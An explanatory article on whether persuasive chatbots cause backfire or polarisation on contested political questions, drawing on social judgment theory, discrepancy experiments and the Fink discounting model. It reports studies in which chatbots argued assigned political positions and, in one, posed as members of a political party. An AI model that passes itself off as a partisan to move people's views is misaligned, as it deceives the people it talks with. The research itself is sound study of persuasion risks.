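# Backfire and polarisation from persuasive AI on contested questions

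## What counts as backfire, and what counts as polarisation?

Backfire occurs when a message shifts someone's attitude away from the position it argues for. Polarisation occurs when opposing groups move further apart, either in what they think about a question or in how they feel about each other.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage. The message is pro-attitudinal for a listener who already supports the increase and counter-attitudinal for one who opposes it. The opponent may move towards the chatbot's position, stay put, or end up more opposed than before. The supporter's view may also shift, which matters a good deal for polarisation. Chatbots readily argue for an assigned position. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which four models were told to argue either for immigration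 or against the minimum wage and did so in every conversation.

The matter is pressing because AI systems can write arguments cheaply, tailor them to the individual and keep up a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that talking with a chatbot shifted British adults' views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale.

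### Measuring attitudes and defining backfire

An attitude, or opinion, is a person's position for or against something, and researchers usually measure it as a number. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) averages three such slider ratings to measure each person's attitude. The three answers were highly consistent, with an internal consistency of .90 before the conversation and .92 after it, where 1 would mean that the questions measured exactly the same thing. Averaging several answers reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one question.

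A message meets resistance when it changes attitudes little or not at all, and it backfires when attitudes move away from it. Resistance wastes some of a campaigner's money, but backfire leaves the campaigner worse off than if they had sent no message. Older papers call backfire "boomerang" or "backlash", and Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, does not distinguish backlash from backfire.

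Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave the idea a formal definition. Imagine three versions of the same person. One receives information in favour of a policy, one receives information against it, and one receives none. Write Y(pos), Y(neg) and Y(control) for the attitude that each version would report, with higher numbers meaning more support. The effects of the information on this person are then:

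- effect of favourable information = Y(pos) − Y(control)
- effect of unfavourable information = Y(neg) − Y(control)

Backfire occurs if favourable information has an effect below zero, or unfavourable information an effect above zero.

Nobody can observe these effects in any one person, because each person experiences only one of the three versions. Experimenters can instead assign many people to the three conditions at random and compare the averages. Most theories of backfire predict it among people who disagree with the message, so Guess and Coppock used answers to an earlier survey to divide participants into proponents and opponents, then estimated the effects within each group. In the minimum-wage case, the chatbot has backfired among opponents if those who talked to it end up less favourable, on average, than similar opponents who did not, and the difference is larger than chance would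 explain.

Identifying backfire requires a control group. If support among opponents who talk to the chatbot falls from 20 to 18 on a 0 to 100 scale, but support among opponents in the control group falls from 20 to 15 over the same days, perhaps after bad news about jobs, then the chatbot raised support by 3 points, even though the first drop looks like backfire on its own. Even without any news, as Coppock notes, answering a question a second time may change how people answer it.

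An experiment of this kind can show backfire but can never rule it out. If half of the opponents gained 6 points and the other half lost 2, the average would show a gain of 2 and hide the people who moved away. Researchers can check subgroups, but the more they check, the more likely they are to find a reversal by chance. They can also check whether opinions are more spread out among people who received the message than among people who did not. Backfire in a minority would widen the spread, but so would a message that moved everyone in the intended direction by different amounts, so Guess and Coppock treat the spread as only partly informative.

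### Why counting people who moved the wrong way is not enough

A simpler method would be to count the individuals whose answers moved against the message. But people's answers also shift between surveys for many other reasons. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) measured the size of this problem in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In their first experiment, 388 Americans rated their belief in 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite consists mainly of meat, on a scale from 0 to 10. About half read a correction after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

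Among people who had read the corrections, an average of 12.65 percent raised their belief in a given claim by two points or more, compared with 24.03 percent among people who had read no correction. The first figure alone therefore does not show backfire, because belief rose this much about twice as often without a correction. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random in this experiment, but they did in a second one, and again corrections did not increase the share of people whose belief rose.

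Part of the rise among uncorrected people was real, since people tend to believe a claim slightly more after seeing it twice. Much of the rest was probably noise, because someone with no firm view may answer 3 one week and 5 another. Corrected people tended to show the most apparent backfire on the claims where the control group's answers were least stable. The rank correlation between stability and backfire was −.61 in one experiment and −.73 in the other. These experiments measured beliefs about facts, and attitudes to policies may be more or less stable, but the same problem arises whenever people answer the same question twice.

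Some chatbot research also uses head-counts. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports how many of 83 participants changed their opinion: 59 percent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 33 percent of those whose chatbot reinforced their view, and 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced. The gap between the first and last groups is evidence that steady disagreement had some effect. But everyone in the comparison talked to a chatbot, so the figures cannot show how many people would have changed their answer without one.

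Noise also creates a false impression of convergence. Some people who score 20 on a first survey scored low by accident and will tend to score higher the next time, while people who score 80 will tend to drift down for the same reason. Two opposing groups can therefore seem to move closer together even when nobody was persuaded. A control group drifts in the same way, so researchers remove the drift by subtracting the control group's change from the treated group's.

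### Issue polarisation and affective polarisation

Issue polarisation is the distance between opposing groups' positions on a question, or the spread of positions towards the extremes. Psychologists use "attitude polarisation" to mean that one person's attitude becomes more extreme, while sociologists who model opinion use "polarisation" to mean that a population has split into two camps. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, warn that these two uses cause confusion. A supporter whose rating of a policy rises from 80 to 86 has polarised in the psychologists' sense, even if everyone in their town supports the policy.

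Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one, and taking the difference. This warmth gap can change while opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. The warmth gap started at an average of 47.5 points. It ended 5.29 points smaller among people whose chatbot agreed with them while posing as a member of the opposing party than among those whose chatbot agreed with them while posing as a member of their own. The first group's positions on the issue showed no detectable shift. A month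 later, the difference in warmth between the groups had faded.

Kim and colleagues also found a fall in perceived issue polarisation, which is how far apart participants believe the two parties to be. In their abstract they shorten the term to "issue polarization", which a reader could easily take to mean a change in participants' own views on the issue.

### How the gap can grow without backfire

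In the minimum wage example, opponents of the increase average 20 and supporters average 80, a gap of 60 points. The chatbot argues for the increase to both groups. The table gives four possible results, with each effect measured against a control group.

| Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters | New averages | Gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | 24 and 84 | 60 | Persuasion in parallel |
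| −4 | 0 | 16 and 80 | 64 | Backfire among opponents |
| +2 | +6 | 22 and 86 | 64 | Persuasion of both groups, supporters more |
| +4 | 0 | 24 and 80 | 56 | Persuasion of opponents only |

A wider gap between supporters and opponents does not prove backfire. The gap reaches 64 points if the chatbot backfires, lowering opponents' support by 4 points and leaving supporters' unchanged. It also reaches 64 if the chatbot persuades both groups unevenly, raising opponents' support by 2 points and supporters' by 6. If the groups are of equal size, average support falls by 2 points in the first case and rises by 4 in the second.

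Coppock uses "persuasion in parallel" to describe people from different groups responding to information in the same direction and by about the same amount. Each group's views shift slightly, but the groups disagree about as much as before. The strong form of his hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which he concedes is trivially easy to refute. The weak form is that information does not persuade one group while backfiring in another, and he reports no exceptions in his own experiments.

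The hypothesis covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support for it usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. A chatbot that names its party while arguing a case gives a group cue and an argument at once, so an experiment on it may be hard to interpret.

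Uneven persuasion is easy to find in real data. In an experiment that Coppock ran with two colleagues, people recruited online read an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. On a 7-point scale, it raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. This widened the gap between the parties, which was already more than a point, by about 0.6. Coppock presents the result as persuasion in parallel, which it is in the weak sense that both parties moved in the same direction.

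John Sides, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, pressed this point in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a published discussion of the book. He observed that when both parties move the same way and one moves further, that party may be catching up with the other or pulling away from it, and the political implications are quite different. Andrew Little, another participant, suggested that groups who see different information may diverge. In the numerical example, supporters who hear only arguments for the increase might go to 84, while opponents who hear only arguments against it go to 16. The gap would then be 68, and everyone would have moved toward the arguments they heard.

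Comparing the size of two movements is also harder than the table suggests. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and by 19 among Republicans, so the gap between them grew. But Coppock points out that the Republican increase was larger relative to each group's starting level, at 90 percent compared with 70 percent for Democrats. The limits of a scale also restrict how far people can move, since a supporter who starts at 98 out of 100 cannot gain 6 points.

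### Disliking a message and being moved by it

People who oppose a policy tend to think poorly of the arguments for it. Banisch and Shamon analysed an online experiment in which 1,078 people in Germany rated seven arguments for and seven against a way of generating electricity, such as coal or wind power. Participants found the arguments for their own side more persuasive. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, a name that Coppock considers misleading because it suggests that people fail to absorb arguments they rate badly. The ratings measure opinions of the arguments, so researchers have to ask about the policy itself to find out whether opinions of it have changed.

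Coppock illustrates the difference with imaginary climate sceptics. They think that 5 percent of studies are of high quality, that a good study would find climate change to be real 1 percent of the time, and that a bad study would do so 95 percent of the time. They then read a study which finds that it is real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance they should assign to the study being good:

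(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0005

The sceptics regard the study as almost certainly worthless. If it had reached the opposite conclusion, the same calculation would have given it about a 51 percent chance of having value. In a companion example, Coppock works out how a report of warming changes the sceptics' belief in climate change. They start at 1 percent, and they think the report would appear with probability 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not. Their belief rises to 1.01 percent, a very small move towards the report's conclusion.

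A poor rating may still be a sign of weaker persuasion. Banisch and Shamon built a model in which people are less likely to take up arguments that conflict with their attitude, and it fitted the measured attitude changes better than a model in which people take up arguments even-handedly. Diana Mutz, in the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, said she had understood motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a preferred conclusion, to produce null effects and not necessarily backlash. A null effect of this kind would be resistance. A participant can be angry with the chatbot, argue back throughout, and still finish a few points closer to its position, so researchers have to measure these reactions separately to find out which has occurred. The survey in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* has distinct questions for anger, silent counterarguing and the attitude itself.

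## What are the latitudes of acceptance and rejection?

The latitude of acceptance is the range of positions on an issue that a person finds acceptable, including the one they prefer. The latitude of rejection is the range they find objectionable, and the latitude of noncommitment covers the positions they neither accept nor reject. These terms come from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif, Carl Hovland and colleagues developed in the 1950s and 1960s, chiefly in books published in 1961 and 1965. According to the theory, a message may persuade, meet resistance or backfire depending on which range it falls into.

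In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, a paper based on a 1958 lecture, Muzafer Sherif objected that a single attitude score hides how much disagreement a person will tolerate. Suppose two people both want a small rise in the minimum wage. One would tolerate anything from a freeze to a large increase, while the other finds every alternative unacceptable. They might give the same rating on a scale from 0 to 100, but a chatbot arguing for a large increase would be defending a position that the first person can tolerate and the second rejects.

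### From judging weights to judging arguments

The theory's account of judgment comes from experiments with physical objects. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, by Sherif, Taub and Hovland, describes one in which six students lifted hidden weights of between 55 and 141 grams and placed each in a category from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In later sessions they lifted another weight, the anchor, before each one they judged, and the experimenters told them to call the anchor 6.

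When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, the students' judgments of the whole series shifted up towards it, an effect called assimilation. When the anchors were much heavier, up to 347 grams, the students put the same weights in lower categories than before; this is called contrast. Each student made 3,000 judgments, and all six showed this pattern with only minor variation.

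Social judgment theory treats a person's own position as the anchor against which they judge other people's positions. A nearby position seems closer to their own than it is, and a remote one seems farther away. The analogy with weights is loose, however. Once the students had agreed to call a 347-gram weight 6, they had good reason to use lower numbers for the other weights, so they may have changed how they used the scale without the weights feeling any lighter. The experiment also could not show whether contrast changes attitudes, because people are not for or against a weight.

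### The predicted response in each range

The table sets out what the theory predicts for a message in each range.

| Where the message falls | How the listener judges it | Predicted effect on attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude of acceptance | Closer to their own position than it is | Movement towards the message |
| Latitude of noncommitment | Closer than it is, if it lies near the edge of what they accept | Some movement |
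| Latitude of rejection | Farther from their own position than it is | Little or no movement, possibly backfire |

Accounts of the theory differ on how persuasive messages in the latitude of noncommitment are. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) describe persuasion as increasingly unlikely once a message leaves the latitude of acceptance. Other accounts hold that the most persuasive message lies at the far edge of the latitude of noncommitment, because that is the furthest position from the listener's own that the listener will still consider.

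The theory's main prediction for a message in the latitude of rejection is resistance, and backfire is a further possibility. Muzafer Sherif wrote that such a message irritates the listener, who "may even" become more uncompromising, and that he and his colleagues suspected a link with the boomerang effects other researchers had reported. Popular summaries also tend to overstate the last row by presenting backfire as the standard response.

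The width of each latitude depends on ego-involvement, which is how closely an issue is tied to a person's sense of self and group loyalties. Highly involved people accept positions less readily and reject them more readily, treating any position that isn't clearly on their side as an opposing one. Their latitude of rejection is therefore wide, and their latitude of noncommitment is narrow or absent. A randomly chosen message is more likely to fall among the positions they reject, which is the theory's explanation for why committed people are hard to persuade.

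### Measuring the latitudes with nine statements

To measure latitudes, the Sherifs and their colleagues wrote nine statements running from one extreme of an issue to the other. For the 1956 US presidential election, statement A was that a Republican victory was absolutely essential, statement E was that the choice was hard to make, and statement I was that a Democratic victory was absolutely essential. Respondents received four sheets, each listing all nine statements. They marked the most acceptable statement on the first sheet, any other acceptable ones on the second, the most objectionable on the third, and any other objectionable ones on the fourth. The statements a respondent left unmarked made up their latitude of noncommitment.

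For example, a researcher might use the method to study views on raising the minimum wage. Ana mildly opposes an increase and rarely thinks about the subject, while Ben campaigns against it.

| Statement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A. An increase is absolutely essential | Most objectionable | Most objectionable |
| B. An increase would do a great deal of good | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| C. On the whole, there should be an increase | Unmarked | Objectionable |
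| D. An increase is slightly better than none | Unmarked | Objectionable |
| E. It is hard to decide | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| F. No increase is slightly better | Most acceptable | Objectionable |
| G. On the whole, there should be no increase | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| H. An increase would do a great deal of harm | Unmarked | Most acceptable |
| I. Preventing an increase is absolutely essential | Objectionable | Acceptable |

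Ana accepts three statements, rejects three and leaves three unmarked. Ben accepts three, rejects six and leaves none.

Suppose a chatbot argues for statement D with Ana and for statement F with Ben. The discrepancy, meaning the distance between the message and the listener's preferred position, is two steps in both conversations. Despite the equal distance, social judgment theory predicts that Ana may move, because D lies in her latitude of noncommitment, while Ben will resist, because F lies in his latitude of rejection. He will do so even though F is on his side of the issue, because it sounds half-hearted to him.

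Real activists have answered much as Ben does. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues report a late-1960s survey of 31 members of Students for a Democratic Society, an American left-wing group. On the bombing of North Vietnam, the members rejected an average of 5.7 of the nine statements, typically all those on the opposing side, the undecided one in the middle and the mildest one on their own side. Students from ordinary sociology classes rejected an average of 2.8.

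In the 1956 study, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues questioned 406 people at three universities in the American Southwest, and sought out student campaigners from both parties. Most of those who preferred one of the three statements at either end rejected more statements than they accepted. Moderates had no marked tendency to do this. Even people working for a party's campaign were reluctant to endorse the most extreme statement on their own side.

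A latitude is a count of statements, so its width depends on how the researchers spaced them. If they had written four statements between E and F, Ben's latitude of rejection would have grown without any change in his views. Carolyn Sherif and colleagues point out that the method assumes that the statements cover nearly the whole range of opinion and that people on different sides would rank them in the same order.

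### The own-categories task

In a second method, the own-categories task, a person sorts a large pile of statements into as many or as few groups as they like, according to how favourable each statement is to something. The task does not ask people to reveal their opinions at the start. In later versions, the researcher asks after the sorting which groups the person finds acceptable or objectionable. Involved people tend to use few groups and to put many statements into the one farthest from their own view.

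Muzafer Sherif describes an early test in which 300 college students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. They sorted them twice, about two weeks apart, once into eleven required categories and once into as many as they liked. Students who had concentrated their statements in the end categories when required to use eleven used only three or four when free to choose. Openly hostile and openly friendly statements stayed where they were, while the ambiguous ones in the middle shifted most, away from the sorter's own position.

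This pattern is contrast in how people judge arguments, and it suggests that a committed listener may hear a balanced statement as hostile. But the students were only sorting statements, and nobody was trying to persuade them, so the test could not show whether this misjudgment affected their opinions.

### The prohibition study in Oklahoma

Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) extended the theory from sorting tasks to persuasion in *Assimilation and contrast effects in reactions to communication and attitude change*. They chose the issue of alcohol in Oklahoma. According to Jackman and Sherif's *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, Oklahoma was the only American state that completely banned the production and sale of spirits. Residents divided into "drys", who supported the ban, and "wets", who wanted to end it.

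Between 1952 and 1954, the researchers compared people in the state who had committed positions on the ban with people who held less extreme views. One of the messages took a position near the middle of the range. Moderate listeners with broad latitudes of acceptance judged it differently from listeners with extreme views and narrow latitudes. Muzafer Sherif attributes the difference to assimilation and contrast. In his account, people hear a message as closer to their own view than it is if they can accept something near it (assimilation), and as more distant than it is if the limit of what they accept lies far from it (contrast).

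The design could not show that involvement caused the difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to be committed or uncommitted, and could hardly have done so. Committed people also held more extreme positions, which alone put them farther from the message. On a nine-statement scale, a message at E is four steps from a person at A and one step from a person at D. Any difference between these two listeners might come from involvement, the extremity of their views or their distance from the message.

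People who belong to a campaigning group may also know more about the issue, have more counterarguments ready and have friends who would disapprove if they wavered. For this reason, Johnson and Eagly left the 1957 study and the Sherifs' other early work out of their review of research on involvement. In their view, these researchers had compared groups with different initial positions and merely discussed the results in terms of involvement.

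People can misjudge a message, or rate it poorly, and still be persuaded by it. For example, a prohibitionist who hears a proposal for limited alcohol sales as a demand for open saloons may still move slightly towards the proposal.

### Separating involvement from extremity

If involvement matters in its own right, it should make a difference among people who hold the same position. Carolyn Sherif and colleagues describe several attempts to test this, including one during the 1966 US Senate campaign in Texas, when many Democrats were undecided or lukewarm about the candidates. Those who remained politically active rejected about as many positions as committed partisans did, so a moderate can have a wide latitude of rejection. Those who had withdrawn from politics rejected few positions and left many unmarked.

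Gian Sarup, one of Carolyn Sherif's co-authors, studied Indian students at American universities, all of whom were favourable to India. He asked ten committed nationalists and ten students who took no part in Indian affairs to sort 50 statements about the country. On average, the nationalists used 3.0 categories and the others used 4.6. The nationalists rejected 30.3 statements and left 3.7 unlabelled, while the others rejected 14.9 and left 13.2 unlabelled.

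Sarup then classified 67 other Indian students as more or less involved by the sizes of their latitudes. The more involved students ranked their nation higher among their personal concerns, just below their families, but the two groups did not differ in how desirable they found India as a place to live or work. This is better evidence than the prohibition study provides that involvement differs from favourability. However, Sarup compared existing groups and did not try to change anyone's mind.

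The survey of activists produced a more awkward result. It included left-wing students and 20 members of Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative group, and covered a dispute about the outflow of gold from the United States. The researchers treated the conservatives as more involved in the issue because they debated it at their meetings and the left-wing students did not. Large shares of both groups took strong positions on the same side. On a 9-centimetre line, the conservatives placed politicians they distrusted an average of 4.8 centimetres from themselves, while the left-wing students placed politicians they distrusted only 2.3 centimetres away.

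The researchers took this as a sign that involvement increases contrast even when extremity does not differ much. But the left-wing students rejected more of the nine statements about gold than the conservatives did, an average of 4.2 against 3.7. The same researchers used the width of the latitude of rejection to measure involvement, and by that measure the left-wing students were more involved. The result therefore contradicts the theory on this measure, although it supports the theory on the other. The study also did not establish where the politicians really stood, so a larger gap on the line is not necessarily an error.

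### Does contrast cause resistance?

In social judgment theory, the listener first judges how far the message is from their own position, and that judgment then affects how much their attitude changes. But contrast and resistance might occur together without either causing the other, since a person who dislikes a message may both describe it as extreme and refuse to be moved by it.

In *Contrast Effects and Attitude Change*, Sarup, Suchner and Gaylord (1991) tested the causal claim by varying how far a single message seemed from participants' own views. They presented a moderately pro-choice message on abortion to 80 members of a pro-life organisation, under conditions that either left contrast at its usual level or reduced it. Among women, reducing contrast moved attitudes towards the message and narrowed the latitude of rejection, which directly supports the two-stage account.

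The support is limited because the attempt to reduce contrast worked only among the women, and the sample was already small. The study also compared two levels of contrast with each other, so it can show that people are easier to persuade when a message seems less distant, but not that the usual level of contrast moves their views away from the message's position.

Carolyn Sherif and colleagues also report an experiment by Bennett Tittler that did include a control group. Tittler measured the attitudes of 255 students on four topics. Two concerned the roles of men and women, which mattered to the students. The others were the historical merits of the German general Paul von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian, O'Keefe. All the students held moderate positions. About two weeks later, roughly half read messages opposing their views, while the control group read about unrelated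 matters such as flu vaccine.

| Topic | Moved towards the opposing side after a relevant message | Moved that way after an unrelated message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's role | 49.5% | 24.5% | 25.0 points |
| Women's role | 58.5% | 36.3% | 22.2 points |
| O'Keefe | 78.1% | 28.5% | 49.6 points |
| Hindenburg | 80.1% | 35.6% | 44.5 points |

Between a quarter and just over a third of the students moved towards the opposing side without reading anything about the topic. After allowing for this, the messages had about half as much effect on the involving topics as on the others, but they still persuaded many people on every topic. The researchers neither expected nor found boomerang effects, since the messages were only moderately distant from the students' positions.

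Random assignment is good evidence that the messages had an effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect was smaller on some topics. Few students could have known anything about an imaginary comedian's career, whereas all of them had years of experience of what people expect of men and women. Carolyn Sherif and her co-authors concede that students may have learned something new about the less involving topics, in which case the difference would be due to prior knowledge rather than ego-involvement.

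### Different kinds of involvement

Johnson and Eagly combined the experiments they considered free of obvious confounding and found that researchers had used "involvement" to mean at least three things. An issue may touch a person's lasting values, which is closest to what the Sherifs meant by ego-involvement. It may affect something the person wants to achieve, or the impression they will make on others. In the minimum-wage example, someone who opposes state control of wages on principle has the first kind of involvement, and a café owner worried about next year's payroll has the second.

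The two kinds of involvement had different effects. Across 15 studies of involvement based on values, highly involved people were less persuaded than less involved people by 0.48 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.57). A standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. Results varied widely between studies, and removing three outliers reduced the difference to 0.32.

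People whose involvement came from a practical goal were more persuaded than others by strong arguments, by 0.31 standard deviations, and less persuaded by weak ones, by 0.26. In an influential explanation, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that people think harder about what they read when they have something at stake. That does not easily explain why involvement based on values reduced persuasion even when the arguments were strong, though by less (0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for weaker arguments). The pattern for practical goals is also less certain than the averages suggest, because it came mainly from studies by Petty, Cacioppo and researchers close to them, and studies by others showed no such effect on average.

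For ego-involvement, the finding that committed people are harder to persuade has survived the removal of the weakest studies, but confounding remains a concern. Ten of the 15 studies sorted people by their own answers, and three compared different topics. Johnson and Eagly reasonably argue that no single confound could explain results from such varied methods, but different confounds could have pushed different studies in the same direction. In a later experiment, people with wide latitudes of rejection resisted counter-attitudinal messages but not pro-attitudinal ones, which is evidence against the idea that they resist all messages.

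None of these averages measures backfire. Johnson and Eagly compared more involved people with less involved people, and the gap between them could be the same size whether the more involved group moved slightly towards the message, didn't move or moved away from it.

### The Sherifs' reply to contradictory findings

By the late 1960s, some studies had found that people changed their views more when a message was farther from their own position, while others had found that they changed less once the distance became large. In *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, Muzafer Sherif argued that differences in experimental conditions helped explain these conflicting results, especially how ego-involving the topic was. A message far from someone's position might fall within their latitude of noncommitment on a trivial topic, but well inside their latitude of rejection on a cherished one. He added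 that the structure of the message, the person delivering it, the setting and the number of answer options also matter.

The argument about involvement is plausible, and it fits the smaller effects that Tittler found on topics his students cared about. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can explain almost any pattern if they may appeal to involvement, the speaker or the setting after seeing the results. Johnson and Eagly divided the studies of value-based involvement by how distant the original researchers had said their messages were, but this did not help predict the results. They regard the finding as ambiguous because researchers may have meant quite different things by a large distance.

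A fair test would measure each person's latitudes in advance, as with Ana and Ben, and then randomly assign people whose preferred positions are equally far from the message to receive it or to receive nothing on the subject. It would also need to measure involvement separately from the latitudes. If researchers classify people as involved because they reject many statements, they cannot use the same answers as evidence that involvement makes people reject more.

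## Does a larger gap between message and listener weaken persuasion or reverse it?

A message far from a listener's own position sometimes persuades less than a closer one, but there is little good evidence that distance alone makes a message backfire. Researchers have proposed four ways in which attitude change might depend on discrepancy:

- Linear: the listener moves a fixed fraction of the distance, so a message twice as far away produces twice as much change.
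- Levelling off: a more distant message produces more change, but each extra step adds less than the one before.
- Inverted U: change rises to a peak and then shrinks towards zero.
- Reversal: beyond some distance, the listener moves away from the message.

A larger gap causes backfire only if it reverses persuasion, moving listeners away from the message's position. In an inverted U, persuasion rises and then falls as the gap grows, because listeners increasingly resist a message as it gets more extreme. Theorists disagree about why. Social judgment theory attributes the resistance to the latitude of rejection, the range of positions a listener finds unacceptable. Other psychologists think that listeners belittle an extreme message or its source, or simply give the message less weight.

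### How credibility moves the peak

Early experiments produced conflicting results on how the gap between message and listener affects persuasion. In 1960, Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and found that they changed their opinions most when the friend's opinion was farthest from their own. Hovland and his colleagues had proposed, after their study of prohibition, that opinion change rises with the gap up to a point and then falls. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, tried to reconcile the two findings by looking at how much people trusted the source.

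Their reasoning came from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people find clashing thoughts uncomfortable and try to reduce the discomfort. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, explains that someone who cannot talk back to the communicator or discuss the message with friends can do this either by moving towards the message or by thinking less of its source. If the source were perfectly credible, only the first option would remain, so even an extreme message would be fully accepted. A source with no credibility would cause no discomfort and therefore no change. With a moderately credible source, people should move towards a moderately distant message but dismiss the source if the message is extreme.

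Aronson and colleagues varied credibility and discrepancy separately, and the results fitted this reasoning. Attitude change rose and then fell as discrepancy grew when the source was moderately credible. With the highly credible source, it rose from small to moderate discrepancies and did not fall significantly at large ones.

In 1966, Bochner and Insko suggested that the earlier experiment's messages had not been extreme enough to make a highly credible source lose its effect. Their own messages recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night to none at all. The highly credible source produced much less change when it recommended no sleep, but the drop was not statistically significant, and a straight line described the results for that source better than a curve. The two experiments suggest that persuasion peaks at a larger gap when the source is more credible, but they leave open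 whether it peaks at all for a highly trusted source. Where persuasion declined at the largest gaps in either experiment, it weakened but did not reverse.

An extreme message is usually also surprising, which makes the effects of discrepancy and surprise hard to separate. Surprise, or "disconfirmation", is the distance between the message's position and the one the listener expected to hear, so changing the message changes both. Surprise also has its own effects. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted mobster was more persuasive when he argued against his own interest for giving law enforcement more power. In a study of 183 college students, Nemecek varied sources and messages to change either surprise or discrepancy while holding the other constant. He expected surprise to account for the whole effect of discrepancy, but discrepancy still made a difference when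 surprise was constant.

### The discounting model

In 1983, Edward Fink and colleagues proposed a formula for the inverted U. It treats a listener's new position as an average of their old position and the message's position, in which a message counts for less the farther away it seems. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, give the current form:

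final position = (w0·s0 + w·Δ·s) / (w0 + w·Δ)

Δ = exp(−γψ)

ψ = kD/P

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s0 is the listener's initial position, and s is the position the message argues for.
- w0 is the weight of the initial position, which reflects how strongly the listener holds it.
- w is the weight of the message before any discounting, which depends on such things as the credibility of its source.
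- D is the discrepancy, or the distance between s and s0.
- P is the listener's perspective, meaning the width of the range of positions they take into account.
- ψ (psi) is the psychological discrepancy, or how far away the message seems to the listener, and k is a positive constant.
- γ (gamma) is a positive number that sets how fast the message loses weight as it seems farther away.
- Δ (delta) is the fraction of its weight that the message keeps. It is 1 when the message seems no distance away and approaches 0 as the apparent distance grows.

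Suppose a listener rates their support for a higher minimum wage at 20 out of 100. Let w0 and w both equal 1, and let γψ equal D/40. If a chatbot argues for a position of 40, the discrepancy is 20 and Δ is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The listener's final position is (20 + 0.61 × 40) / (1 + 0.61), or about 27.6, a shift of 7.6 points. The table gives the results for more distant messages, as well as the results without discounting (Δ fixed at 1) and with a source whose messages carry four times the weight (w = 4).

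| Message's position | Discrepancy | Δ | Movement | Movement without discounting | Movement with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.61 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.29 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.14 | 9.5 | 40.0 | 28.1 |

The chatbot moves the listener most by arguing for a position of about 71. If it argues for a more extreme position, the listener moves less, but never away from the message. This is because the listener's final position is a weighted average of their old position and the message's position, and both weights are positive, so it must lie between the two. An inverted U is therefore not evidence of backfire. A researcher who sees persuasion shrinking at large distances cannot assume that it would become negative if the messages were more extreme.

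The same formula covers several of the early findings. Without discounting, it gives a straight line. Quadrupling the message's weight moves the peak from about 71 to about 89, which resembles the effect of credibility in the 1960s experiments.

The formula also implies that a message will persuade more if the listener has a wider range of positions in mind. Doubling P in the example would raise the movement caused by the message at 100 from 9.5 to 21.5 points. Fink and his colleagues tested this idea in 1983 by giving people an extreme message and a moderate one in different orders. People changed more when the extreme message came first, presumably because it made the moderate one seem less distant. The discounting model also fitted the results better than a straight line did. However, the evidence for any discounting was weak among people who read only one message. The estimate of γ for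 them was 0.004 (standard error 0.003), compared with 0.015 (standard error 0.004) for people who read two.

### Four versions of the model

In the original model, a distant message loses weight while its position stays the same. Huang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives.

| Version | What changes as the message seems farther away | Can it produce backfire? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight discounting (the original) | The message carries less weight | No |
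| Scale-value pullback | The message keeps its weight, but the position it contributes to the average shrinks | Yes |
| Independent | The final positions are the same as under pullback, but the listener sees the message's weight and position as they are | Yes |
| Complex | The message carries less weight and also seems more extreme | No |

The pullback version replaces the original formula with (w0·s0 + w·Δ·s) / (w0 + w). With the numbers from the minimum-wage example, messages at 40, 70 and 100 would change the listener's position by about +2.1, 0 and −3.2 points. The most extreme message, which persuades under the original formula, therefore backfires under this one.

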